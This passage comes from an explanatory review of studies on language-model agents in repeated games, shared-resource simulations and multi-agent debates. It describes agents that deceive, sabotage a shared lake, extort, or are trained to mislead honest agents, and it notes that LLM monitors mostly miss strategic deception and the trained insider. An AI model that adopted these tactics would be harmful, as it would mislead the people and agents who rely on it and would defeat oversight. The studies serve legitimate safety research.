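Some defections are mistakes. A model can misread the record of play, or a supplier can fall short because its stock spoiled, as in the catering contracts. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the second player retaliates while the first goes back to cooperating. The first then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating until another mistake breaks the pattern. Each earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. Two players who never cooperate again after a defection do even worse, earning 1 point a round each.

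If both players forgive a third of defections, each retaliation after an accidental defection has a one-in-three chance of being skipped, and skipping one restores cooperation. In each round where only one side defects, the pair earns 5 points instead of 6. It takes three such rounds on average, including the accident, to return to cooperation, so the pair loses about 3 points in total. Two tit-for-tat players would lose 1 point a round indefinitely.

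### Early models disagreed

In 2023, GPT-4 forgave too little. If another player defected even once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which made it less forgiving than tit-for-tat. The result was the same when Akata and colleagues changed the labels and order of the options and when they used points, dollars or coins. They then told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns the most possible against such a player, but by then it was mostly exploiting a cooperator and hardly defending itself.

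GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it went back to cooperating in the third round. By default, it treated a defection as deliberate.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more variety among Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds in each setting, against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. To check that bad play didn't come from misunderstanding, the researchers also quizzed the models on the rules and the record of play, and the models mostly answered between 80 and 100 per cent of the questions correctly.

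Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents that cooperated in up to 40 per cent of rounds. Above that level its cooperation rose steeply, and its play resembled unconditional cooperation once opponents cooperated in more than 70 per cent of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with hostile opponents, and at a high rate, though not in every round, with opponents that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in under 30 per cent of rounds with any opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with one that never did.

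Later summaries omit these differences between models. Das and Dube cite the paper as evidence that language models have difficulty restoring trust after a betrayal, which fits Llama 3. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites it as evidence that language models cooperate far more than people do, which fits Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 better.

Fontana and colleagues also scored the models on three of the traits that Axelrod saw in tit-for-tat: niceness (never defecting first), forgiveness and retaliation. No model showed all three against any opponent. By contrast, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reported in 2025 that its models were nice, provocable and generous. However, their opponents were classical strategies, many of which react to the other player's moves.

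Random opponents don't react to the agent's moves, so forgiving them achieves nothing, and defecting in every round always earns the most. With the usual payoffs, an agent that always cooperates with an opponent that defects in 20 of 100 rounds scores 240 to the opponent's 340. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 300, so the opponent exploits the agent, gaining 40 points while the agent loses 60. Llama 2's play against mostly friendly opponents came close to this.

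The clearest case of excessive forgiveness came from a preliminary test in which Llama 2 played an opponent that always defected. When Llama 2 could see the whole history of the game, it switched to defecting after five to ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully from about round 50. When it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured positive options and used long prompts poorly. They gave all three models the ten-round window in the main experiment because it produced the sensible response, but this excluded the condition in which Llama 2 was easiest to exploit.

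Payne and Alloui-Cros measured forgiveness in their 2025 tournaments. Gemini returned to cooperation after 3.4 per cent of the defections it suffered while cooperating, and OpenAI's model did so after 16.5 per cent. With the usual payoffs, both rates are below the 26 per cent limit for a game with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. When that chance rose to 25 per cent, Gemini's rate fell to 1.7 per cent, in line with the theory. OpenAI's model shifted in the opposite direction. When the chance was 75 per cent, it cooperated almost unconditionally and retaliated in only 5 of its 194 decisions.

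### Extortion

An exploiter can do better than defect all the time by cooperating just often enough to make the victim's cooperation worthwhile. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines an extortion strategy as one that guarantees its player a surplus larger than the co-player's by a fixed percentage. The surplus here is whatever a player earns above the 1 point a round from mutual defection:

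extortioner's average − 1 = k × (co-player's average − 1)

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can enforce such a ratio in the long run, whatever the other side does, by basing its chance of cooperating on the moves in the previous round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used strategies of this type to test language models. The table shows its strongest extortioner (k = 3) and its most generous player.

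| Moves in the last round | Extortioner cooperates next | Generous player cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% |
| Only the agent cooperated | 53.8% | 100% |
| Only the scripted player cooperated | 0% | 18.2% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% |

The extortioner never forgives a defection, and it often defects even after both sides have cooperated. Its cooperation probabilities imply that over 30 rounds, an agent that always cooperates would earn about 55 points and the extortioner about 113. If the agent always defects, the extortioner never cooperates, and each earns 30. Mutual cooperation would give each 90.

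An agent that only wants points should give in to this extortioner, because it would earn 25 points more than by defecting, though the extortioner would get most of the benefit. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) notes that the victim can raise its own payoff by changing its play, but that this also raises the extortioner's. According to *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Press and Dyson claimed that a player who understood its opponent would rationally cooperate rather than face endless mutual defection.

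The case for refusing depends on the extortioner offering better terms in response. Refusal lowers its score by 83 points in the example, so an extortioner that can learn has a strong reason to change its terms. Against a fixed script, which can't learn, the agent only loses points by refusing. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes a tournament of 204 strategies in which sophisticated players recognised extortion and adapted to it.

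### What SODE measured

Jung and colleagues had five small open models play 30-round games against strong and mild versions of the extortioner and the generous player, 50 games against each. Three of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The other two, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, are standard instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow users' requests. The researchers calculated two differences:

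discrimination = cooperation rate with generous players − cooperation rate with extortioners

drop = cooperation rate after mutual cooperation − cooperation rate after the agent cooperated and its co-player defected

An unconditional cooperator scores 0 on both. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on the drop.

| Model | Type | Discrimination | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
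| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Two of these figures put a bound on how often the model forgave. A cooperation rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so Qwen's drop of 0.93 means that it cooperated at most 7 per cent of the time after a co-player exploited it, well below the limit of one-third. Llama's negative drop means that it cooperated more often after exploitation than after mutual cooperation, and at least 28 per cent of the time. The differences don't show the actual rates for the other three models. Olmo, for example, may have scored near zero because it cooperated with everybody or with nobody.

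Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models show "passive compliance" and are vulnerable to exploitation, whereas reasoning models defect too readily for immediate gains. Two instruction-tuned models are weak evidence for a claim about the whole class, and Olmo, a reasoning model, also failed to discriminate. Compliance also wasn't clearly worse than defection here. Against extortioners, the reasoning models ended up near mutual defection, where each side earns about 1 point a round, which is less than an agent would have earned by giving in completely.

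Qwen's resistance was partly due to a mistake. In its written reasoning, it assumed that the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability p, calculated that defecting earns 4p + 1 points and cooperating only 3p, and defected. This calculation favors defection against everyone, including generous players, because it ignores how the co-player will respond. Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not produce the highest total. Qwen's discrimination rose to 0.80, as it kept cooperating with generous players while its cooperation with extortioners collapsed as quickly as before. The reminder barely changed Llama's discrimination, which went from −0.12 to −0.10.

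The instruction-tuned models did respond to other players' conduct, however. In single-round games with strangers, they cooperated about 37 percentage points more often when the stranger had a good public record than a bad one. The prompts for these games summed up the stranger's past moves in a single score, whereas the repeated games gave the models only the two lists of moves. Llama and Gemma may have had more trouble judging a player from the lists than acting on that judgment.

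### Newer models and silent defectors

Affonso's comparison of 25 models includes how often each cooperated immediately after its co-player cooperated or defected. The table shows the newest large models from three companies, followed by the four models that forgave most.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
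| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |

All 25 models forgave less than a third of defections. The comparison with that limit is rough, because Affonso pooled ten games with different payoffs, including some for groups. The large models also played each scripted opponent only once per game, so Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5 per cent is based on 179 decisions. That rate is still so far below a third that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

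A model can therefore be strongly inclined to cooperate and still forgive very little. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models but stopped cooperating after nearly every defection. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four recent models wrote complete strategies for the game instead of choosing moves one at a time. The paper reports a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, but that bias doesn't show that the strategies readily forgive defection.

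Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated, as did the smaller Llama in SODE. Affonso calls it exploitable by anyone who learns to defect. Defecting would be the best reply to it, but with the usual payoffs a constant defector would earn only about 1.9 points a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on the set-up. It cooperated in 19.9 per cent of Affonso's rounds, but *The Memory Curse* reported 100 per cent for the same model.

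Excessive forgiveness is thus a fault of particular models under particular prompts, and most of the clear cases involve old or small models. Llama 2 forgave a constant defector when it had a long history to read, and OpenAI's older models stopped retaliating when the game was likely to end soon. Exceptions among newer models include Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, which kept giving to groups that gave nothing. A low rate of forgiveness in one experiment doesn't show how the same model will behave in another, since adding one sentence to the prompt made GPT-4 forgive and made Qwen more cooperative with generous players.

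### Defectors who apologise

The defectors in Affonso's games said nothing, but in *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) let defectors apologise, and newer models forgave far more often. Two copies of the same model read a description of a prisoner's dilemma round that had supposedly just ended. Each decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After reading each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In most trials, the models also had a summary of one earlier round. The table shows what happened after one player defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

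| Model | Exploited player cooperated next | Apologising defector cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 48% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both experiments, and its rate rose from 0.4 to 46 per cent. The apology may not be the only reason. Affonso announced that the game would last ten rounds and included some opponents that always defected, while Ufeoshi and colleagues described one or two rounds of a repeated game. Claude's results suggest that apologies matter, because the exploited player cooperated only 46 per cent of the time when the defector didn't apologise. But Claude chose when to apologise, so the cases with and without an apology may have differed in other ways.

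Some of these rates are high enough to be risky. Ufeoshi and colleagues used three sets of payoffs, for which the forgiveness limits are two-thirds, three-quarters and zero. An agent exactly at the limit for each set would forgive 47 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude forgave much more often than that, so each must have exceeded the limit for at least one set.

Most of these cases led to no exploitation because the apologies were usually honest. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising for a defection, so an exploited copy usually lost nothing by forgiving. Mistral's apologies were much less reliable. It defected again about half the time after apologising for a defection, and it also apologised for the other player's defections. In all 30 trials where one Mistral copy had exploited the other with no earlier history, both apologised and then defected.

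Every model played only copies of itself, so none was tested on another model's apologies. If Claude responded to Mistral's apologies as it does to those from its own copies, it would return to cooperation three times out of four with a partner that defects again half the time. An adversary could go further and apologise after every defection, since apologising carries no penalty. In about half of the trials with an earlier round, the defector had also defected in that round, but the published rates combine these with the other trials, so they don't show whether a second defection and apology made the models less likely to return to cooperation.

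Ufeoshi and colleagues also tested apologies that came with compensation. An apologising player could take over some of the other's penalty points, which in principle lets a defector give back what it gained. Forgiving a defector that really does so is much safer, because defecting then leaves it no better off. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro offered compensation after a defection, mutual cooperation followed. Claude and Mistral also offered it, but without the same result. The transferred points had no effect on later scores in this experiment, so even players that offered compensation gave up less than they seemed to.

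## What one defector does to a group that shares a resource

In a two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the player that cheated it. In a group that shares a resource, the same response usually hurts the other cooperators too. If one of four fishing crews takes too much from a lake and the others respond by overfishing, the fish run out for everyone. Fines can be aimed at one player, but they usually cost whoever imposes them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), for example, an agent pays 1 token to take 3 from another. Every cooperator benefits if the defector then behaves better, so each would prefer that somebody else pay. The group also may not know whom to fine if its members see only how much the whole group took.

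### A lake shared by four

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that grows back. In its fishing game, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch. They then see what everyone caught and discuss it, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The game lasts 12 months.

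Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, illustrate the danger with four agents who agree to take 10 tons each. A total catch of 40 is sustainable, so each agent can earn 120 over the year. Now suppose one of them agrees to the limit and secretly takes 25. The group catches 55 a month, and under GovSim's doubling rule the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, which isn't enough for the fourth month's catch. (The stock falls more slowly in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' own illustration and runs out in the seventh month.)

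What each side ends up with depends on how the other three react when they see the first month's catches.

| Response of the three cooperators | Lake | Each cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taking 10 | Empty in month 4 | 32 to 40 | 75 to 100 |
| Take as much as they can | Empty in month 2 | About 33 | About 48 |
| Cut back to save the lake | Lasts all 12 months | 95 | 300 |

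In the last row, the cooperators take 5 each in the second month, which lets the lake refill, and 8 each from then on. This is their best response if nothing will change the defector's behaviour, but it is also the only one that lets the defector earn more than the 120 it would have made by keeping the agreement. The cooperators face much the same choice as the victim of an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma, except that a cooperator who refuses also ruins the other cooperators.

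A more careful defector could take 20. The group would then catch 50, the remaining 50 would double to 100, and the lake would look as healthy as if everyone had kept the agreement. The defector would earn 240 over the year and the others would still earn 120 each. The others would notice only if they checked individual catches.

### A greedy newcomer

The first GovSim experiments used five agents, so the lake could sustain a catch of at most 10 tons each. Most models of the time emptied it even without a defector. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of simulations across the fishing game and two equivalent games about pasture and pollution.

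Piatti and colleagues then let four GPT-4o agents play for three months before adding a fifth. They prompted the newcomer, which hadn't seen the earlier months, to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent, and the average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. The average catch per agent fell by almost half, from 66.0 to 34.8, and catches became much less equal. The size of the drop in the survival rate is very uncertain, because it amounts to three of only 15 simulations, five for each of the three games.

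In one simulation that went well, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, and the others then talked it into taking less. This newcomer was selfish but not trying to destroy the lake. It wanted as many fish as possible over a year, so it had its own reasons to listen if others explained that the stock was running out. Discussion also helped groups with no newcomer. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the agents from talking, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. But the agents rarely used discussion to hold each other to account. Only about 1 per cent of messages fell into the category that covered both excuses and punishment, and agents who had caught too much usually avoided the subject.

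### Six ways to be uncooperative

*The Subtle Art of Defection* used the same simulation with newer models and more determined adversaries. Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one of four agents uncooperative in one of six ways, most based on ideas from game theory. The table lists the six ways from the soonest collapse to the latest in the fishing game with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
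|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Moves early to set terms that the others have little choice but to accept |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share |
| Threat | Demands a large catch and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects |
| Panic buying | Overfishes early for fear that others will do so first |
| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises while planning to break them |
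| Punishment | Overfishes once somebody else exceeds a limit |

Rather than rely on a simple instruction to be greedy or deceptive, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the strategies in advance. It drafted five plans for each behaviour, setting out what the agent would say and catch each month. It then discarded any plan that broke the game's rules or didn't fit the behaviour, and scored the rest:

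plan score = (fit with the behaviour + expected gain + difficulty of detection + persuasiveness) / 4

The uncooperative agent received the highest-scoring plan in its prompt. After each month, Claude revised the plan for the remaining months as little as possible to account for what the other agents had said and done.

This preparation made the adversary far more destructive. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, catch, equality and restraint into one score for the group's health. A single plan with no checking, scoring or revision cut the score to 51.1 per cent of its normal level, and the full procedure cut it to 16.1 per cent. A group that withstands a casually prompted defector may therefore still fail against one with a plan.

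To check that the agents behaved as intended, three human annotators read five simulations of each behaviour and marked whether it was present. They found it in 29 of the 30 (the paper's reported accuracy of 96.7 per cent). The one miss was panic buying according to the paper's text, but strategic deception according to a table in the appendix. The check shows that the agents followed their roles, but it does not show that anyone is likely to meet such agents in practice.

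### Collapse within seven months

Groups of cooperators survived all 12 months without ever overfishing with only two of the six models, although the headline result is stated for such groups in general. The other part of the headline result is that groups with one uncooperative agent collapsed within one to seven months.

| Model | Survived, all cooperative | Survived, one uncooperative | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative |
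|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures for uncooperative agents are averages over the six behaviours. Mistral-7B emptied the lake in the first month with or without an adversary, so its results don't show what a defector does. The two OpenAI models give the clearest evidence, since their groups never failed without an adversary and usually failed with one. These groups also had an easier task than the 2024 groups, because four agents taking 10 tons each leave a margin of 10 tons a month that five agents don't have.

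The defectors probably didn't profit on average. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 47.7 tons, and the measure of inequality rose from 0 to 0.3. If the three cooperators caught equal amounts, these figures imply that the defector caught roughly 105 tons and each cooperator about 29. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives about 99 and 40 tons. In both cases the defector caught much more than each cooperator but less than it would have by cooperating, so its behavior was closer to sabotage than exploitation.

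The prompts help explain why. The greedy agent's instructions told it to deplete the area "as quickly as possible" and never to compromise. An agent that wanted the most fish would have taken less each month to keep the lake from running out. The instructions also ruled out the kind of persuasion that had worked on the 2024 newcomer. Kulshreshtha and colleagues therefore show how much damage a determined saboteur can do, but they show much less about what an ordinary selfish agent would do.

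### What the detectors missed

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also asked a language model to read the conversation and name the uncooperative agent, if there was one. One prompt listed 12 warning signs adapted from a psychological test, including flattery, deceit and lack of remorse. A simpler prompt, which only described the shared task and asked whether anyone was acting uncooperatively, did better.

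Both approaches easily identified threats and open greed but mostly missed strategic deception and panic buying. Threats were understandably easy to identify, since the agent announces each month that it will take 25 tons and empty the lake if anyone objects. A deceptive agent sounds like everyone else, and the procedure that generated its plan had rewarded plans that were hard to detect.

GovSim publishes every catch, so a few lines of ordinary code could compare each agent's catch with the agreed limit and flag a liar the first time it overfished. Panic buying is harder to judge this way, because a frightened agent and a greedy one may take the same amount. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured how often the detectors identified the uncooperative agent when there was one, but they don't report how often the detectors accused an agent when all of them were honest. They also didn't test whether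 a correct warning would have kept the fish stock from collapsing.

### When agents can single out the defector

Persistent defectors do a different kind of damage when other agents can respond to them individually. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed 104 agents in a network where each had about six neighbours. Every agent played a separate prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against each neighbour for five rounds. Five agents were extremists, prompted to exploit trust and never forgive. Ordinary agents knew which neighbour they were facing and could see the last three rounds the two had played.

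With GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate over the five rounds was 83.0 per cent with extremists and 95.4 per cent without them. With GLM-4.7, the rates were 65.4 and 77.9 per cent. When extremists were present, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents earned an average of 1.54 points per game, more than 30 per cent below their usual level. The gap lasted through all five rounds for all three models, but none of these societies collapsed as the lake did.

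The cooperation rates include the extremists' own defections, which exaggerates their influence on others. Five extremists with six neighbours each play in about 30 of the 312 games in a round. Even if the ordinary GPT-5.5 agents never cooperated with an extremist, the published figures imply that they cooperated with one another at most 92 per cent of the time, slightly less than before. The extremists appear to have had a much larger indirect effect on the DeepSeek agents. If every game with an extremist had ended in mutual defection and nothing else had changed, average earnings would have fallen by only about 5 or 6 per cent, so most of DeepSeek's loss must have come from ordinary agents defecting against one another.

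The agents' memories suggest how this could happen. After each round, an ordinary agent summed up all its games in at most two sentences about whether cooperation or defection felt safer. In five published examples, the agent named the extremist but began with the general statement that "cooperation feels unsafe". An agent that carries that note into its next game may punish a neighbour who did nothing wrong. The way the experiment recorded memories may have encouraged this excessive suspicion.

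Chen and colleagues publish five pairs in which the ordinary agent cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the game. Each extremist scored 9 points, below the 15 it could have earned from mutual cooperation. In another exchange, the ordinary agent cooperated twice more to try to restore trust. That extremist scored 17 points and the ordinary agent scored 2.

### One missed payment

A partner who cooperates until the end can also cause a group to fail. In the collective-risk game, six players must together pay 120 units into a pool to avoid a catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues found that most models adjusted their payments to their partners. For all except Grok 4.20, the type of scripted partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in how much they paid, while the probability of catastrophe and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent. When grouped with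 five generous Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units, about half its fair share.

Models can adjust to their partners without responding well to them. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played the most profitable strategy in 186, and in all 186 that strategy happened to be the equal share they usually contributed.

Groups that paid exactly the equal share were fragile. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents usually paid 2 units each per round, which brings the pool to exactly the 120-unit target after ten rounds. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen tended to pay nothing in the last round. If the other payments are on schedule, that leaves the pool 2 units short.

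Nobody benefits when Qwen skips a last payment that the group needs. Suppose that missing the target brings a 90 per cent chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's savings. If the group reaches the target, each player keeps 20 units. If Qwen withholds the last 2 units and the group falls short, Qwen holds 22 units but has only a 10 per cent chance of keeping them, so they are worth 2.2 on average. Each partner's savings are worth 2.0. Qwen had no hostile instructions, and it skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't.

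Qwen's first nine payments gave no sign of the problem, and after the tenth there was no time to respond. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 agents could absorb the missed payment because they paid a little or a lot more than they had to. One extra payment of 2 units by any member would cover it.

### Credulity or the game's rules

In the fishing game, agents that lied did less damage than agents that were openly greedy or threatening, which suggests that credulity was not the main cause of collapse. The comparison is rough, because the six behaviours also differed in how much the agent caught and when. Still, deception does not explain why a group would lose its lake to an agent that announced its plan every month.

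The cooperators could talk, cut their own catches or overfish in return, but they couldn't fine the defector or exclude it. The punishing agents show how crude it is to overfish in return. In one sample plan, the agent warned the others not to take more than 8 tons, then took 40 every month after someone took 15. Even a full lake could sustain that only if the other three, two of whom had done nothing wrong, cut back to about 3 tons each.

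The rules didn't make every collapse inevitable, though. If the three cooperators had noticed an agent taking 25 tons, they could have sustained the lake by cutting their own catch to 8 tons each. Their failure to do so may reflect misplaced trust, poor planning or a refusal to make up for a cheat's overfishing, and survival times alone don't show which. A direct test would give the same group the power to fine or expel the same defector.

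Giving agents the power to punish may not be enough to sustain cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents in a game with costly punishment contributed less than agents in the same game without it. Calling the punishment a fee or a deduction didn't change this, which suggests the cost mattered more than the wording.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five fishing agents propose laws, written as short computer programs, and adopt them by majority vote. The simulation enforced the laws, which could limit catches, impose penalties or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month to survive. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75.0 per cent with them, though the difference is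 no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Laws made little difference when the lake couldn't feed everyone.

The agents were very reluctant to expel anyone. Laws whose preview named the member to be removed made up 16.9 per cent of proposals, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. Rehm then put a single expulsion law to the vote in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. None of these groups contained a planted defector, and the members facing removal had usually done nothing wrong and simply needed food, so agents might be more willing to expel a member who cheats.

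Catch limits passed much more often, 35.4 per cent of the time. They also avoid most of the problems with punishment, since nobody has to identify the defector, accuse it or pay to fine it. In the four-agent lake, an enforced limit of 12 tons per agent would keep the stock at 100 even if every agent caught the full amount every month.

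## How a deceptive team member misleads joint problem solving

In experiments on joint problem solving, agents share a goal, usually to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, while an adversarial co-agent tries to steer the group to a wrong one. The adversary's only aim is to make the group fail, unlike a seller who lies about its costs to get a better price. It does harm through bad arguments, which are hard to police. An enforced catch limit works because anyone can count fish, but the other agents can't tell how bad an argument is without working out the answer themselves.

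### How a debate works

Most of the experiments use a format called multi-agent debate, which runs as follows.

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its answer.
2. A script copies the other agents' answers and explanations into each agent's prompt.
3. Each agent reads them, reconsiders, and keeps or changes its answer.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and the most common answer becomes the group's.

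At step 1, the adversary gives a wrong answer, usually one the experimenter assigned, and argues for it confidently. At step 2, the other agents receive this argument in the same form as the honest arguments. The adversary then repeats its answer in every round, whatever the others write.

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three GPT-3.5 agents. The agents were asked why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflow, in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. Both honest agents correctly answered that the languages' standard functions don't check the length of text. The adversary blamed a missing check on external memory. After reading this argument, one honest agent switched, calling the wrong option "a more encompassing answer". The adversary also had a vote, so this one switch gave the wrong answer a two-to-one majority.

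The loss of group accuracy is how far the share of correct group decisions falls. The switch rate describes individual agents:

switch rate = correct agents that change to a wrong answer / agents that were correct before reading the others

The same switch rate can lead to very different losses in accuracy. Suppose three honest agents all start with the right answer to each of 100 questions, and the group's answer is the majority vote of those three. If the adversary converts one agent on every question, a third of the agents switch but the group still gets everything right. If it converts two agents on 50 of the questions and none on the rest, the switch rate is the same but the group's accuracy falls by 50 percentage points.

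In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), a single judge, rather than a vote, decides between a neutral explanation of the truth and a forceful defence of a falsehood. The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. A second version of the rate gives more weight to mistakes the judge makes confidently. Across five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this weighted rate was generally lowest when arguments were limited to 90–120 words. Phi-4, one of the two largest models, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong.

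### The 2024 attack

Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates among two honest agents and one adversary. They drew 100 questions from each of four tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and US Supreme Court cases (Scalr). The table shows how many percentage points the group's accuracy changed between the first answers and the last round.

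| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA | Scalr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | +2.6 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 | −25.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 | −12.2 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 | −9.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 | −16.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

The honest agents agreed with the adversary more at the end than at the start in every group except GPT-4o's, where agreement fell on all four tests. The GPT-4o agents still lost 6 points of accuracy on MMLU, so something other than the adversary's persuasion must have contributed to that loss.

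GPT-4o may have done well partly because the adversary, which apparently ran on the same model, was weak. When the adversary drafted several arguments and a separate scoring step picked the most convincing one, the GPT-4o group lost 5 points on TruthfulQA instead of gaining 2.6.

Longer debates didn't help. In runs of up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA, agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but they still lost accuracy from round to round. Amayuelas and colleagues also warned the honest agents that one participant might be an adversary, which helped some models but not others.

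### An insider trained to persuade

All the models in that experiment are now old, and the adversary had only a prompt. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more capable adversary, trained to mislead a particular group. The honest agents were three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with one prompted to be extremely suggestible and the other two to be neutral and cooperative. The group debated 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for three rounds, and the adversary's vote didn't count.

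| Adversary | Accuracy of the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained model | 61.0% |
| Strongest earlier persuader | 42.8% |
| Trained insider | 25.4% |

The suggestible agent can't account for all of this, because even if it got every question wrong, the two neutral agents must have averaged no more than 38 per cent. In one published exchange, the agents had to add 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neutral agent correctly answered 10, then switched to 12 after reading the insider's claim that this was the total. The honest agents' prompts limited their arguments to one to three sentences, so they may have checked little of what they read.

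Ju and colleagues also gave a transcript of each debate to a monitor, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, and asked it to name any adversary. It identified the trained insider in 13.0 per cent of debates and the strongest earlier persuader in 58.7 per cent. It also named an adversary in 20.5 per cent of debates that had none, so its identifications would be weak evidence. In 68.5 per cent of debates, the honest majority chose the insider's answer and the monitor failed to identify the insider.

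Three existing methods that filter or restrict what agents read from one another helped only partly, with accuracy under attack between 32.3 and 46.1 per cent. Honest agents retrained on examples of the attack did far better, scoring 68.8 per cent with the insider present and 68.1 per cent against the earlier persuader, which they had not seen in training. However, the insider had no chance to adapt to the retrained agents, and a new one trained against them might do better.

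The insider had an advantage over a stranger because it knew the honest agents' instructions and had records of their past debates. The gap between the two trained persuaders is also less clear than it appears in the table, because they did about equally well on the kind of question that the earlier one had trained on.

In a separate game, three honest agents tried to gather at the same point on a line. A trained insider cut their success rate from 45.8 to 14.0 per cent, but had no effect when it could message only one of them. Ju and colleagues also tried six other models as the honest agents, and only Gemma-3-12B was unaffected.

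### Groups that agree too early without an adversary

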